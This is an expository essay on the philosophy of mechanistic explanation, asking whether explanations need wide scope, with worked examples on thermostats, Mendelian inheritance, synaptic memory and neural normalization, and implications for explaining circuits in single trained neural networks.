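# Whether Mechanistic Explanations Must Have Wide Scope, and What Follows for Single Neural-Network Circuits

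## What mechanistic explanation is, and what its scope means

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing its parts, what each part does, and how the parts work together. Biologists use this kind of explanation to show how a cell makes a protein from the instructions in its DNA, and neuroscientists use it to study how a brain stores a memory. Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the New Mechanists have made it a central topic in the philosophy of science. They were reacting against an older view that explaining an event means deriving it from a general law.

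A law covers many cases by its nature, but a mechanistic explanation replaces laws with a description of parts and how they work, which may fit only one species or device. Philosophers disagree about whether such a narrow description can be a good explanation. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers often work out how one trained network does something without knowing whether any other network does it the same way.

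### Phenomena, mechanisms and models

Every mechanistic explanation starts from a *phenomenon*, which is something a system does, stated precisely enough to test an explanation of it. A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose activities and organization together produce the phenomenon. Philosophers proposed several competing definitions in the 1990s and 2000s, and most have since settled on a deliberately undemanding one close to this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls it the "minimal mechanism" and gives the greenhouse effect as an example. The parts are the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb some of that radiation, so heat gets in more easily than it escapes.

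A mechanism differs from a heap in that its parts are organized. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a mantle clock and a pile of sand. The clock stops if two of its parts are swapped, whereas swapping two grains of sand changes nothing about the pile, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains.

The phenomenon also determines what belongs to the mechanism. A clock's varnish is part of the clock but not of the mechanism that moves the hands. This is why *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which sets out a scale for judging computer simulations of social behaviour, tells modellers to make the phenomenon measurable before they propose any mechanism. This also matters for arguments about generality, because two people who disagree about how many systems an explanation covers may have different phenomena in mind, one coarse ("it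 keeps the room warm") and the other fine ("it switches on 40 seconds after the window opens").

Some early definitions required a mechanism to work regularly. The minimal definition drops that condition because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers wanted to make room for mechanisms that work irregularly or only once. A mechanism can therefore be unique under the current definition. This doesn't settle whether mechanistic explanations must have wide scope, because a description of a real mechanism can still be a poor explanation.

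A *mechanistic model* is such a description, offered as an explanation of the phenomenon. It might be a diagram, a set of equations or a few paragraphs of prose. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, summarizes the standard view that the model explains by conveying facts about how the system responsible for the phenomenon works, and that it must be largely true. Some philosophers speak as though the mechanism itself were the explanation, and Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, argues that much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing mechanisms, representations of them, and explanations. The distinction is useful here because only a model can have scope. A description of a particular clock's workings, for example, might fit that clock alone or ten thousand others as well.

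Someone who asks "Why does it do that?" may want to know how the thing came to be that way or how it works. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life. An explanation of how children develop it covers the growth of the hippocampus and how parents talk with their children, while an explanation of how people encode such memories covers which parts do the encoding and how they fit together. Philosophers call the first kind of explanation *etiological* and the second *constitutive*. The dispute about scope is almost entirely about constitutive explanations, and "mechanistic explanation" below means an explanation of how something works.

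### The 3M requirement

A model can reproduce what a system does without explaining it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver gives the example of Ptolemy's model, which traces the planets' paths across the night sky but does not explain why they move as they do. Similarly, a machine built from Tinkertoys can play tic-tac-toe, but nobody thinks its blueprint explains how people play.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a model *phenomenal* if it describes what goes into a mechanism, what comes out and what modulates the output, and leaves out the relevant causal structure in between. What does such a model need before it explains? Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, answered with the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. It has two parts:

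- the variables in the model correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon;
- the dependencies that the model posits among those variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the components.

An equation might use one variable for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and another for the number of open channels in that membrane. The equation meets 3M if the cell has such channels and opening them changes the voltage as the equation implies. If the second variable were only a number chosen to make the equation fit the data, that part of the equation would describe the cell's behaviour without explaining it.

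Read strictly, this wording looks like an all-or-nothing test that every variable has to pass. Kaplan's own version, in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011), is looser. It holds that computational models have explanatory force "to the extent that" they describe the mechanisms responsible for a phenomenon. On this reading, a model may contain some terms that correspond to nothing in the brain and still explain to the extent that the rest of it does correspond. The two versions are probably closer than they look. The philosopher Lauren Ross, a critic of the requirement, reads Kaplan and Craver, too, as saying that explanatory status comes in degrees. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 3M never required a complete description, only that a constitutive explanation convey some information about the mechanism.

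Others think that even the loose version requires a model to match its target too closely. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adopts a relaxed successor, 3M++, which allows the model's internal structure to differ from the target's. The mapping between them must use the same kinds of transformation that relate individuals within the target population. This affects scope because no two brains of the same species match part for part, so even a model of a mechanism in one species has to generalize a little.

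None of these versions of the requirement mentions a second kind of system. Kaplan and Craver speak of *the* target mechanism, and a model of a mechanism found in only one species could fully satisfy both conditions. Kaplan has since defended limited scope outright, in reply to an argument based on computations that different neural circuits share.

### Two thermostats

The *scope* of a model is the range of systems to which it applies. Scope is narrow if the model applies to only one system or one taxon (a group of organisms classed together, such as a species or the birds), and wide if it applies to many different systems. Scope is easy to confuse with a model's invariance, detail and accuracy. Comparing two household thermostats shows how it differs from each.

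Both thermostats switch the heating on when the room falls below a chosen temperature and off when it rises above it. The older one senses temperature with a strip of two metals bonded face to face. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends, and at the chosen temperature its free end breaks an electrical contact. The newer one instead uses a thermistor, a component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A small circuit turns the resistance into a voltage, compares this with a reference voltage that the user sets, and opens or closes a switch accordingly.

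Engineers can describe the strip with some precision. If one end is fixed and the two layers are equally thick and equally stiff, the free end moves by approximately

d = ¾ × (α₁ − α₂) × ΔT × L² / h

where α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which the two metals expand with temperature, ΔT is the change in temperature, L is the length of the strip and h is its total thickness. For brass bonded to Invar, an alloy that hardly expands at all, the difference in expansion is about 18 millionths per degree. A strip 50 millimetres long and 1 millimetre thick will then move about 0.17 millimetres when the room warms by five degrees.

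The equation holds under many changes to the device. If the strip is twice as long, its end moves four times as far, and if it is twice as thick, the end moves half as far. If both layers are brass, the strip doesn't bend at all, so the heating never switches off. *Invariance* is the range of changes within a system under which a stated dependence continues to hold. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who required that a model of a mechanism describe each component by a generalization that survives interventions on that component. Invariance has limits. The equation fails, for example, if the strip is heated until it deforms permanently. Within those limits, the model can be used to work out what would happen under many different alterations to the device.

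The equation does not apply to the electronic thermostat, which has no strip and so no value for L. The strip model is therefore narrow in scope, since it applies to only one kind of thermostat, but it is highly invariant within that kind. A generalization can also have wide scope and low invariance. Suppose every thermostat in a town, old and new, happens to be set to 19 degrees. That generalization covers thousands of devices of both kinds, but it becomes false as soon as somebody turns a dial.

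*Detail* is how much of the mechanism a model describes. "A sensor responds to the temperature, something compares the response with a setting, and a switch opens or closes" is true of both thermostats. This description gets its wide scope by *abstraction*, which means leaving out detail without saying anything false. Biologists do the same when they write "DNA → RNA → protein" and leave the particular sequence to be filled in later. Abstraction often widens scope, but having little detail is not the same as having wide scope. A vague sketch of a machine that exists in only one copy applies to only that machine. A model can also be both detailed and wide in scope if a great many systems share the details, as the bimetallic thermostats in a million houses do.

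*Accuracy* depends on whether the parts and activities in the model are the real ones. Someone who had never opened the electronic thermostat might assume that it contained a metal strip and draw up a detailed model that correctly predicted when the heating would come on. The model would describe a way the device could work, but not how it does work. Mechanists usually ask for a model that is accurate enough for its purpose rather than perfect. The strip equation assumes two equally stiff metals, which brass and Invar are not quite, but the error hardly matters for setting a thermostat. An accurate model of one device doesn't show how many other devices are built like it. Researchers test accuracy by changing a part and checking whether the system responds as the model predicts, which they can do on a single device.

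### Networks and circuits

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does its task well. Today's language models also contain *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in a text to another. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce one behaviour, and a *model instance* is one trained network, with its own architecture, training data and weights. An account of training explains how a network came to behave as it does, while an account of a circuit explains how it works now and may be true of only one model instance.

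### Three strengths of the demand for wide scope

People who say that a good explanation should be general may mean any of three things.

The *necessity claim* is the strongest. It holds that a model covering only one system or taxon does not explain, even if it describes that system accurately. This implies that the strip equation would explain nothing if only one bimetallic thermostat had ever existed, but would start to explain once a factory made copies, even though nothing inside the first thermostat had changed. That is an odd result, and a defender of the claim has to say why the copies make the difference. A single clear case of a narrow model that explains would refute the claim.

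According to the *improvement claim*, a narrow model can explain, but a model explains better the more systems it covers. One counterexample won't refute this claim. Refuting it requires comparisons between models that differ only in scope, and such pairs are hard to find because the usual way to widen a model is to remove detail. For example, the sensor-and-switch description of thermostats covers more devices than the strip equation does, but it can't be used to work out what happens when the strip is twice as long. Kaplan and Craver's view bears on which of the two explains better. As Hochstein reports, they hold that, other things being equal, a model explains more when it identifies more of the *relevant* features of a mechanism. If they are right, abstraction that drops relevant features reduces explanatory power, even when it widens coverage.

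The weakest is the *separate-good claim*, that wide scope is valuable but its benefits are not explanatory. On this view, a model that fits many systems saves work and supports predictions about systems nobody has examined yet, but a narrow model can explain its phenomenon just as well, even if it is of little use for studying similar systems. A mechanist can accept this claim without changing their account of explanation.

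None of the three depends on whether *all* scientific explanation is mechanistic, which is a separate and much larger dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several candidates for non-mechanistic explanation, including appeals to the shape of a network of connections, to purposes or to mathematical necessity. Someone could accept all of these and still ask whether a mechanistic explanation has to cover many systems.

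The three claims have different consequences for a circuit in one neural network. If the necessity claim is true, researchers who have worked out a circuit in a single model instance have explained nothing until they find it in others. If only the improvement claim is true, they have an explanation, and finding the circuit in more networks would make it better. If scope is a separate good, they may already have explained that network's behaviour completely, even if they know almost nothing about other networks.

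## The demand for generality: laws and unification

The idea that a good explanation must be general owes much to the law-based view of explanation that the New Mechanists reacted against. Later philosophers still required generality but put less weight on laws. They argued that science explains by *unification*, which means explaining many phenomena with few patterns of reasoning. Neither view counts against a model that fits only one system as clearly as it first appears to.

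### Covering laws

The classic version of the older view is the *covering-law account*, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. As Philip Kitcher summarizes it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the phenomenon and whose premises include at least one law of nature.

Hempel thought an explanation works by showing that the phenomenon was to be expected. If a flagpole is 10 metres high, the sun stands 30 degrees above the horizon and light travels in straight lines, then the pole's shadow on level ground must be 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. Anyone who knew these premises could have predicted the length.

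*Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?* (Leuridan, 2010) lists the usual conditions for the strict law that such an argument requires: it has no real exceptions, has unlimited scope, mentions no particular object or place, and is somehow necessary rather than accidental. "No emerald has a mass greater than 1,000 kilograms" may be true everywhere, but nobody thinks it is a law, and philosophers have found it hard to say what it lacks.

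An explanation can use a strict law, which has the widest possible scope, and still apply to only one thing, because its other premises describe particular circumstances that may never recur. If only one bimetallic strip had ever existed, an engineer could still derive its movement from general laws of heat expansion and elasticity, together with the strip's length, thickness and metals. The model would fit only that strip, even though the laws would hold for metal everywhere. The necessity claim concerns the scope of the model rather than that of the laws behind it, so Hempel's account does not support it.

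Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2020), in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, argue that mechanistic explanations are themselves a kind of covering-law explanation, and that this often accounts for part of their explanatory power. On their view, a mechanism behaves as it does because the principles that govern the features of its parts all apply together, given how the parts are arranged. If they are right, mechanists need general principles about the parts, but the arrangement need not occur more than once.

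The covering-law account ran into trouble because a generalization can cover a case without explaining it. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt and then drops it into water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so the argument has the form the account requires, but the spell plays no part in dissolving the salt. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, two of the New Mechanists, made a similar point about metabolism. A fixed ratio relates the oxygen that cells consume to the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Stating this ratio covers many cases but doesn't explain why it holds in any of them.

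Biology also has few strict laws, if any. Mendel's laws of inheritance have exceptions, and most generalizations about living things hold only for some species, on Earth, during one period of evolutionary history.

### Leuridan's case for weaker laws

Leuridan accepts all this but thinks that mechanists still depend on laws of a weaker kind. He takes the idea from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell. A *pragmatic law* is a generalization that people can use to predict, explain or manipulate something, even if it has exceptions. Mitchell grades these laws by strength (how close the regularity comes to holding every time) and by stability (the range of conditions, and the size of the region of space and time, in which it holds). Leuridan then makes four claims:

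- every mechanism depends on regularities, both in its overall behaviour and in the behaviour of its parts;
- there may be regularities that have no mechanism underneath;
- an adequate model of a mechanism has to include pragmatic laws;
- scientists can establish pragmatic laws without referring to any underlying mechanism.

Leuridan concludes that mechanisms cannot replace laws. Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply that mechanists never said they could. Scientists obviously use generalizations to describe phenomena, design experiments and take measurements. They also point out that Leuridan considers only mechanisms that he defines as stable arrangements producing stable behaviour, so such mechanisms behave regularly by definition.

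Leuridan supports his claim about the parts with a thought experiment. If every part of a machine behaved at random, the machine would be very unlikely to do anything regular. Craver and Kaiser correctly reply that it still could. But their reply has limited force, because they concede that textbook mechanisms nearly always have parts that behave regularly. This regularity is what matters to a working biologist.

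Craver and Kaiser's reply to the third claim bears more directly on scope. A biology textbook may explain a process with a labelled diagram of one representative cell. The diagram contains no general statement, but a reader can learn from it how the process works. The number of cells it fits depends on what other cells are like, and need not appear in the diagram. If they are right, two people could agree on every detail of a model and disagree only about its scope.

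The fourth claim rests on randomized drug trials. Doctors can find out whether a drug works without knowing how it works by assigning patients to groups at random. Craver and Kaiser object that good randomization itself takes knowledge of mechanisms. For example, a survey of homelessness that picks people at random by street address will miss homeless people. But this only shows that experimenters need to know something about how their methods work, not that they must know how the drug works, so Leuridan's point stands.

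Leuridan is less convincing about how findings carry over to new cases. Thomas Hunt Morgan worked out how fruit flies in his laboratory inherit traits, and he expected the results to hold for wild flies and for other species. Leuridan takes this as a sign that biologists cannot separate mechanisms from laws. As Craver and Kaiser point out, calling a regularity stable merely asserts that it carries over. If the results do hold elsewhere, it is because other organisms have similar mechanisms of heredity. Researchers can check for this similarity by comparing two species at the stages where their mechanisms are most likely to differ, a method the philosopher Daniel Steel developed.

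Craver and Kaiser add that scientists sometimes care about only one case, such as how AIDS first reached South Korea or why fish are disappearing from the Chesapeake Bay. These examples are weaker than they seem because they call for etiological explanations, which the dispute about scope hardly concerns.

Andersen (2011) argues in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities* that laws describe regularities and mechanisms explain them, so mechanisms are an alternative to laws, not to regularities. Biologists knew the patterns of inheritance long before they knew what produced them, and they started their research from those patterns. A mechanism may depend on smaller regularities, such as the reliable copying of DNA, but a further mechanism inside it can explain those.

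### Must a mechanism work regularly?

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), a founding paper of the New Mechanism, defined mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they produce "regular changes" from start to finish. James Bogen challenged the word "regular" in 2005, and Machamer came to agree with him. The minimal definition now in use leaves the word out.

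Bogen held that something counts as a mechanism because of how it works when it works, however rarely that happens. The mechanism by which a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter works only about one time in ten. A rusty chainsaw still has a mechanism even if it starts only occasionally and for no obvious reason.

These examples don't settle the matter, because "regular" can apply to almost anything. As Craver and Kaiser complain, Leuridan would count a mechanism that works once in a million attempts as regular, since "once in a million" is a stable frequency. Andersen also allows regularities to be statistical and leaves open how often a mechanism must work.

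Craver and Kaiser report a deeper argument of Bogen's, that causation is local. If a universe contained only two billiard balls, and they collided once and flew apart, the collision would seem to be a fact about those two balls alone. It would be odd to say that they affected each other only if other balls had collided elsewhere.

In a second example, neurons A and B both connect to a third neuron, C. Each makes C fire half the time when it fires without the other, and C never fires on its own. On one occasion all three fire. A may have made C fire, or B may have, or both. The known frequencies are the same in every case, so we can't use them to determine which happened. If there is still a fact about which happened, causation involves more than regularity.

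Not all mechanists go as far as Bogen. Stuart Glennan distinguished complex systems, which have stable arrangements of parts, from one-off chains of events, such as a boy hitting a baseball that bounces off a tree and breaks a window. Craver and Kaiser treat the one-off chain as a limiting case of a mechanism. Yet Glennan and Craver seem to accept Woodward's requirement that interactions between parts be invariant, which those interactions can meet even if nobody builds a second copy of the machine.

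Most of this debate conflates regularity within one system, which does the same thing many times, with regularity across many systems that do the same thing. If only one bimetallic thermostat existed, it might still switch the heating on and off 50,000 times before it broke. It would be very regular, but a model of it would have the narrowest possible scope. Conversely, a manufacturer may sell a million car airbags of one design, and a model of that design has wide scope even though each airbag inflates at most once.

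A mechanism that works repeatedly within one system satisfies the 2000 definition. So even if Bogen is wrong and a mechanism has to work regularly, it doesn't follow that a model of it must apply to many systems. This is easy to miss in Mitchell's notion of stability, which combines the range of conditions under which a regularity holds with the size of the region in which it holds. A larger range of conditions may mean only more invariance in one device, while a larger region usually includes more devices.

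Experimenters also need repetition most, because they can keep altering parts only if the system works many times. They do not need a second system for this. A single trained neural network suits the method well because it can process as many inputs as they like.

### From fewer facts to fewer patterns

A different argument for generality is based on unification. In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that explanations help people understand the world by reducing the number of facts they have to accept without explanation. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for several separate laws about how gases behave. Someone who accepts the theory no longer has to accept each of those laws without explanation.

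Facts are difficult to count, however. Joining two laws with the word "and" produces one sentence but doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the world. Friedman needed a rule for deciding which statements count as independent, and Kitcher showed in 1976 that Friedman's rule had technical faults. Kitcher's own account, published in 1981 and developed in 1989, counts *patterns of argument* instead.

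Kitcher's general argument patterns are built from *schematic sentences*, which are sentences with some of their words replaced by letters. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". (An allele is a version of a gene, and a homozygous organism has two copies of the same one.) *Filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter. Here, A must be the name of an allele and P the name of a trait. A general argument pattern consists of an argument made of schematic sentences, their filling instructions, and a note of which lines are premises and which follow from which.

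His simplest worked example is Mendel's account of inheritance:

1. There are two alleles, A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. Each individual in the family has a stated pair of alleles.
4. A parent passes on either of its two alleles with a probability of one half.
5. Therefore the offspring of a given cross should have certain pairs of alleles in certain proportions.
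6. Therefore they should have traits P and P′ in certain proportions.

In peas, A could be the allele for round seeds and a the allele for wrinkled ones. If both parents are Aa, the probability that a seed gets a from both is ½ × ½, or one quarter. Three quarters of the seeds should therefore be round. The same form works for any other trait that one gene controls in this way, and only the words in the blanks change.

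Patterns differ in how tightly they restrict the arguments that fit them, which Kitcher calls their *stringency*. If a pattern allowed anything in its blanks and any kind of reasoning, every argument would fit it and it would unify nothing. Useful patterns lie between this extreme and the opposite one, where a pattern is so strict that only one argument fits it.

Kitcher then compares whole bodies of explanation:

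1. Start with all the statements that scientists accept at a given time.
2. Consider the different sets of valid arguments that derive some of these statements from others. Each set is a *systematization*.
3. For each systematization, find the patterns that generate all its arguments. Anyone who uses a pattern must accept every acceptable argument that fits it. A person can't use a pattern to explain the path of Mars and then refuse to let it explain the path of Venus.
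4. Rank the systematizations. A systematization does better if it yields more conclusions, if its patterns are more stringent and if it uses fewer of them.

For Kitcher, the explanations are the arguments in the best systematization. He gives no formula for weighing the number of conclusions, the number of patterns and their stringency against one another, and he allows that there may sometimes be no fact about which systematization is best.

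Generality of this kind doesn't depend on laws. Kitcher traces genetics through four successive patterns, each covering more cases than the last. Mendel's handles one gene with two alleles. Later patterns allow for several genes, for genes on the same chromosome that tend to be inherited together, and finally for the DNA sequences themselves. The theory came to cover more cases by dropping its general laws. Even the rule that an allele has a one-half chance of reaching each offspring has exceptions, so the last pattern leaves a blank in its place.

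### Counting patterns for two kinds of thermostat

The two thermostats described earlier make a small test case, since they have the same capacity but different mechanisms. Suppose a town has ten bimetallic thermostats and ten electronic ones. For each of the 20, engineers know the temperature at which it switches off and how a particular alteration to one of its parts would change that temperature, which gives 40 facts to derive.

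One way to systematize them is to use a single loose pattern, based on the sensor-and-switch description that is true of both kinds. This pattern yields the 20 switching temperatures but not the effects of the alterations, because it doesn't mention the length of a strip or the resistance of a thermistor. Two strict patterns, one for each mechanism, yield all 40.

| | Patterns | Switching temperatures derived | Effects of alterations derived | Stringency |
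|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loose pattern | 1 | 20 | 0 | low |
| Two strict patterns | 2 | 20 | 20 | high |

The strict pair of patterns yields more conclusions and is more stringent, but the loose option uses only one pattern. Kitcher's criteria seem to favour the strict pair, but they don't require that choice. If the engineers cared only about the switching temperatures, both options would yield 20 conclusions, and the choice would depend on whether the added stringency justifies an extra pattern, which Kitcher leaves open. People who want a single explanation for a capacity with several mechanisms can't simply appeal to unification, because it may favour several narrower explanations.

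We can add a twenty-first thermostat, the only one in which a gas-filled bellows expands as the room warms and pushes a switch. A strict pattern for it would be the third pattern and would add only two conclusions, one about its switching temperature and one about an alteration. Two conclusions seem too few to justify another pattern, which raises the question of whether a model of this one device could count as an explanation.

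A highly invariant model can do well by Kitcher's measure even if its scope is a single device, because Kitcher counts conclusions rather than systems. An engineer can use a good model of the bellows to derive its position at a hundred different temperatures, or the effect of fifty different alterations. These conclusions all concern one device, but they add as much to the total as the same number of conclusions about different devices would.

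For Kitcher, an argument explains if it belongs to the best overall systematization, so whether a narrow model explains depends on the alternatives. If the engineers can derive the same conclusions from an equally strict pattern that they already use elsewhere, the special pattern for the bellows is redundant. If they can't, leaving it out means losing those conclusions. Kitcher's account implies that some narrow explanations fail, but it doesn't imply that they fail because they are narrow.

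The account has an awkward consequence. If the bellows pattern only just missed a place in the best systematization, a factory could get it included by making a thousand copies, since each copy would add new conclusions. The necessity claim has the same odd result, but here it arises only in borderline cases. Someone who thinks explanation depends only on what goes on inside a system will find it hard to accept even there.

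### Unification and causal direction

A more familiar objection concerns the direction of causes. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow. The same equation lets us derive the height from the shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. If an explanation is just an argument that fits a widely used pattern, it is unclear why this derivation doesn't count as one.

Kitcher replies that the shadow argument belongs to a worse systematization. People normally explain the height of a tower by what its builders planned, whether they carried out the plan and whether the tower has stayed up. Similar arguments work for objects of all kinds, including those that cast no shadow. Adding a pattern that derives heights from shadows would therefore increase the number of patterns without yielding any new conclusions.

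Kitcher also reverses the usual order between explanation and causation. He holds that our idea of what causes what comes from the patterns that best unify our beliefs, whereas most people would say that a tower explains its shadow because it causes the shadow. On his account, individuals pick up causal beliefs from their community rather than by comparing systematizations themselves, and the community's beliefs reflect a long scientific effort to explain much with few patterns.

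This works less well where arguments run equally well in both directions. Astronomers can use Newton's laws and a planet's current position to calculate where it will be next year or where it was last year. Both calculations use the same laws and yield about as many conclusions, but most people would say that earlier positions explain later ones and not the other way round. Counting patterns does not seem to distinguish the two, whereas a mechanist can say that causes come before their effects.

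Kitcher challenges mechanists in return, with what may be the best argument that they need generality. Noble gases such as neon hardly ever react, and chemists explain this by their full outer electron shells. Suppose someone recorded everything that happened to every atom in a flask of neon and oxygen. The record would include the full shells, but also many other features of the atoms, and according to Kitcher, nothing in it would mark the shells as the feature that matters. Chemists know that the shells matter because they have a general theory of how elements combine.

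He is right that merely watching one system rarely reveals which of its features are relevant. But researchers can often change the system too, as an engineer does by altering the strip in a single thermostat. Chemists can't empty the outer shell of a neon atom and still have ordinary neon, so they compare it with other elements. This comparison provides evidence about which features matter, but it doesn't follow that an explanation of neon's behavior is good because it also covers other elements.

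### Unification among causal explanations

A philosopher can value unification without using it to define explanation or causation. Glennan ended a 2002 paper, *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation*, by arguing that mechanistic explanations can also provide understanding by unification when systems that looked different turn out to contain the same kind of mechanism. On this view, causation is prior to unification, which depends on whether the world happens to contain similar mechanisms.

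Arnon Levy applied a similar idea to neuroscience in 2016. He proposed that researchers take their causal explanations as given and ask how unified the collection is. If a few kinds of causal model recur across many brain areas and tasks, the collection is highly unified. Levy keeps Kitcher's way of counting but drops his claim that the count determines what counts as an explanation. A model of one unusual circuit would still explain that circuit, although it would do little to unify neuroscience.

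Erik Weber and Merel Lefevere (2017) argue that unification is useful because it answers *resemblance questions*, which ask why different things are alike. One such question is why so many species learn to connect a signal with the food or shock that follows it. A separate causal explanation for each species would not answer that question unless somebody also identified what the explanations had in common.

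Craver has a different idea of unity, which he compares to a mosaic. He thinks neuroscience becomes unified when different fields help explain the same mechanism. His main example is spatial memory in rodents. Psychologists study how the animal finds its way through a maze, and anatomists and physiologists study how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a map of it. Other researchers study how connections between hippocampal cells grow stronger, and molecular biologists study the receptors that trigger this strengthening by letting calcium into a cell. Findings at each level limit what can be true at the others.

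A mosaic of this kind does not need wide scope, because it could be complete for one species even if no other animal remembered places in the same way. Unlike Levy's unity, which spans many mechanisms, Craver's connects the levels of a single mechanism.

### One mechanism for memory or several?

The two ideas came into conflict in 2023, in a dispute about how brains store memories. Neurons communicate at junctions called synapses, and the *efficacy* of a synapse is how strongly a signal from one neuron affects the next. Most neuroscientists think that animals form and store memories through changes in synaptic efficacy, although some think that molecules inside the cells store them long-term. Eric Kandel and other leading researchers call the synaptic hypothesis unifying because it seems to apply to very different kinds of memory in very different animals.

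Craver thinks that this lumps several mechanisms together. People can remember a single event after one exposure, but habits form and fade slowly. If changes at synapses underlie both, he argues, we should expect those changes to follow different timetables in different parts of the brain. Some evidence suggests such differences. Researchers usually strengthen synapses in the hippocampus with bursts of rapid stimulation. In the striatum, which is important for habits, they often use carefully timed pairs of signals instead, and dopamine receptors on the cells there affect the result.

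Defenders of unification answer that the similarities are just as real. Drugs that stop neurons from making new proteins interfere with memory in many tasks, including finding a platform hidden under water and learning to fear a sound, while damage to the hippocampus has more selective effects. In both the hippocampus and the striatum, whether a synapse becomes stronger or weaker depends on which of the two neurons fires first. Researchers who knew this rule from one region used it to find out how synapses change in another, which would be surprising if the grouping were only a matter of convenience.

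Unificationists infer that synaptic models explain more than models of particular brain structures because the synaptic relationships are more "invariant", a word they use more broadly than it is used here. If blocking protein production impairs one rat's memory in several different tasks, the relationship holds under changes within a system, which is invariance in the narrow sense. If blocking it also impairs memory in mice and sea slugs, the model has wide scope. The evidence from different tasks is a reason to think that the model has identified something important in the rat. The evidence from slugs is a reason to expect the same thing elsewhere, but it is much less clear that it improves the explanation of what happens in the rat.

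The disagreement is partly about which phenomenon needs explaining. An explanation of why a particular synapse in the striatum has grown stronger has to mention the receptors in that synapse, and adding that the hippocampus follows a similar timing rule doesn't improve it. But even a complete model of the striatum can't explain why so many brain regions and species store memories by changing their synapses. That phenomenon spans many systems, so explaining it requires a model with wide scope.

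## The argument from computations that different circuits share

Neuroscientists have found circuits that do the same computation with different parts. This gives critics of mechanistic explanation a more specific argument than laws or unification do. If the parts vary while the computation stays the same, a description of one circuit's parts seems to leave out what matters most. In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) developed this argument against Kaplan's earlier work, and Kaplan replied in 2017.

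### Multiple realization

*Multiple realization* means that different mechanisms produce the same capacity or computation, as the two thermostats do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind. In 1967 he used it against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. If pain were a single kind of brain state, every animal that feels pain would have to be capable of that state. But animals with very different brains seem to feel pain. For example, mammals have a cortex and reptiles do not, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

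Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in a 1974 paper. Economists can generalize about money, but money may consist of coins, paper, shells or entries in a ledger, and no physical description picks out all of these and nothing else. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have generalizations of their own that do not reduce to physics. In a review of Kaplan's edited collection *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, Dewhurst calls Fodor's paper the classic defence of psychology's autonomy.

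Putnam and Fodor argued against identity and reduction, and neither argument implies that a model of one system fails to explain that system. Putnam could have accepted a complete account of how the human brain produces pain, as long as nobody claimed that pain in an octopus must work the same way. Multiple realization counts against narrow mechanistic explanations only if we add a premise about what a good explanation has to cover.

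### Normalization

The dispute centres on *normalization*, a computation in which a circuit divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Neuroscientists proposed it to explain a puzzling finding in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Some neurons there respond strongly to a bar at one angle. For example, a neuron may respond to vertical bars and hardly at all to horizontal ones. If an experimenter lays a horizontal bar over a vertical one, the neuron responds less than it did to the vertical bar alone. An older model, in which the neuron simply adds up its inputs, could not explain this.

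David Heeger proposed in 1992 that other neurons nearby, including those that respond to horizontal bars, reduce the first neuron's response by division. A general form of the equation, which he and Matteo Carandini gave in 2012, is

Rⱼ = γ × Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

where

- Rⱼ is the response of neuron j, here in spikes per second;
- Dⱼ is the input that drives neuron j, before any normalization;
- Σₖ Dₖⁿ is the sum of the driving inputs to all the neurons in the group, each raised to the power n (the group here includes neuron j itself);
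- γ sets the overall size of the response;
- σ is a constant that prevents division by zero and affects how soon the response levels off as the input grows;
- n is an exponent, which averages about 2 in the primary visual cortex.

Let γ be 100, σ be 10 and n be 2, and suppose neuron j receives a driving input of 20. If its neighbours receive no input, its response is 100 × 400 / (100 + 400), or 80 spikes per second. If five neighbours each receive an input of 10, they add 500 to the denominator, and the response falls to 100 × 400 / (100 + 400 + 500), or 40 spikes per second, even though neuron j's own input has not changed. The horizontal bar has this effect because it drives the neighbours without driving neuron j.

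If the whole image then becomes stronger and every input doubles, the numerator quadruples. But the denominator grows almost as much, so the response rises only from 40 to about 43. The neuron's response therefore depends mostly on how its input compares with its neighbours' inputs.

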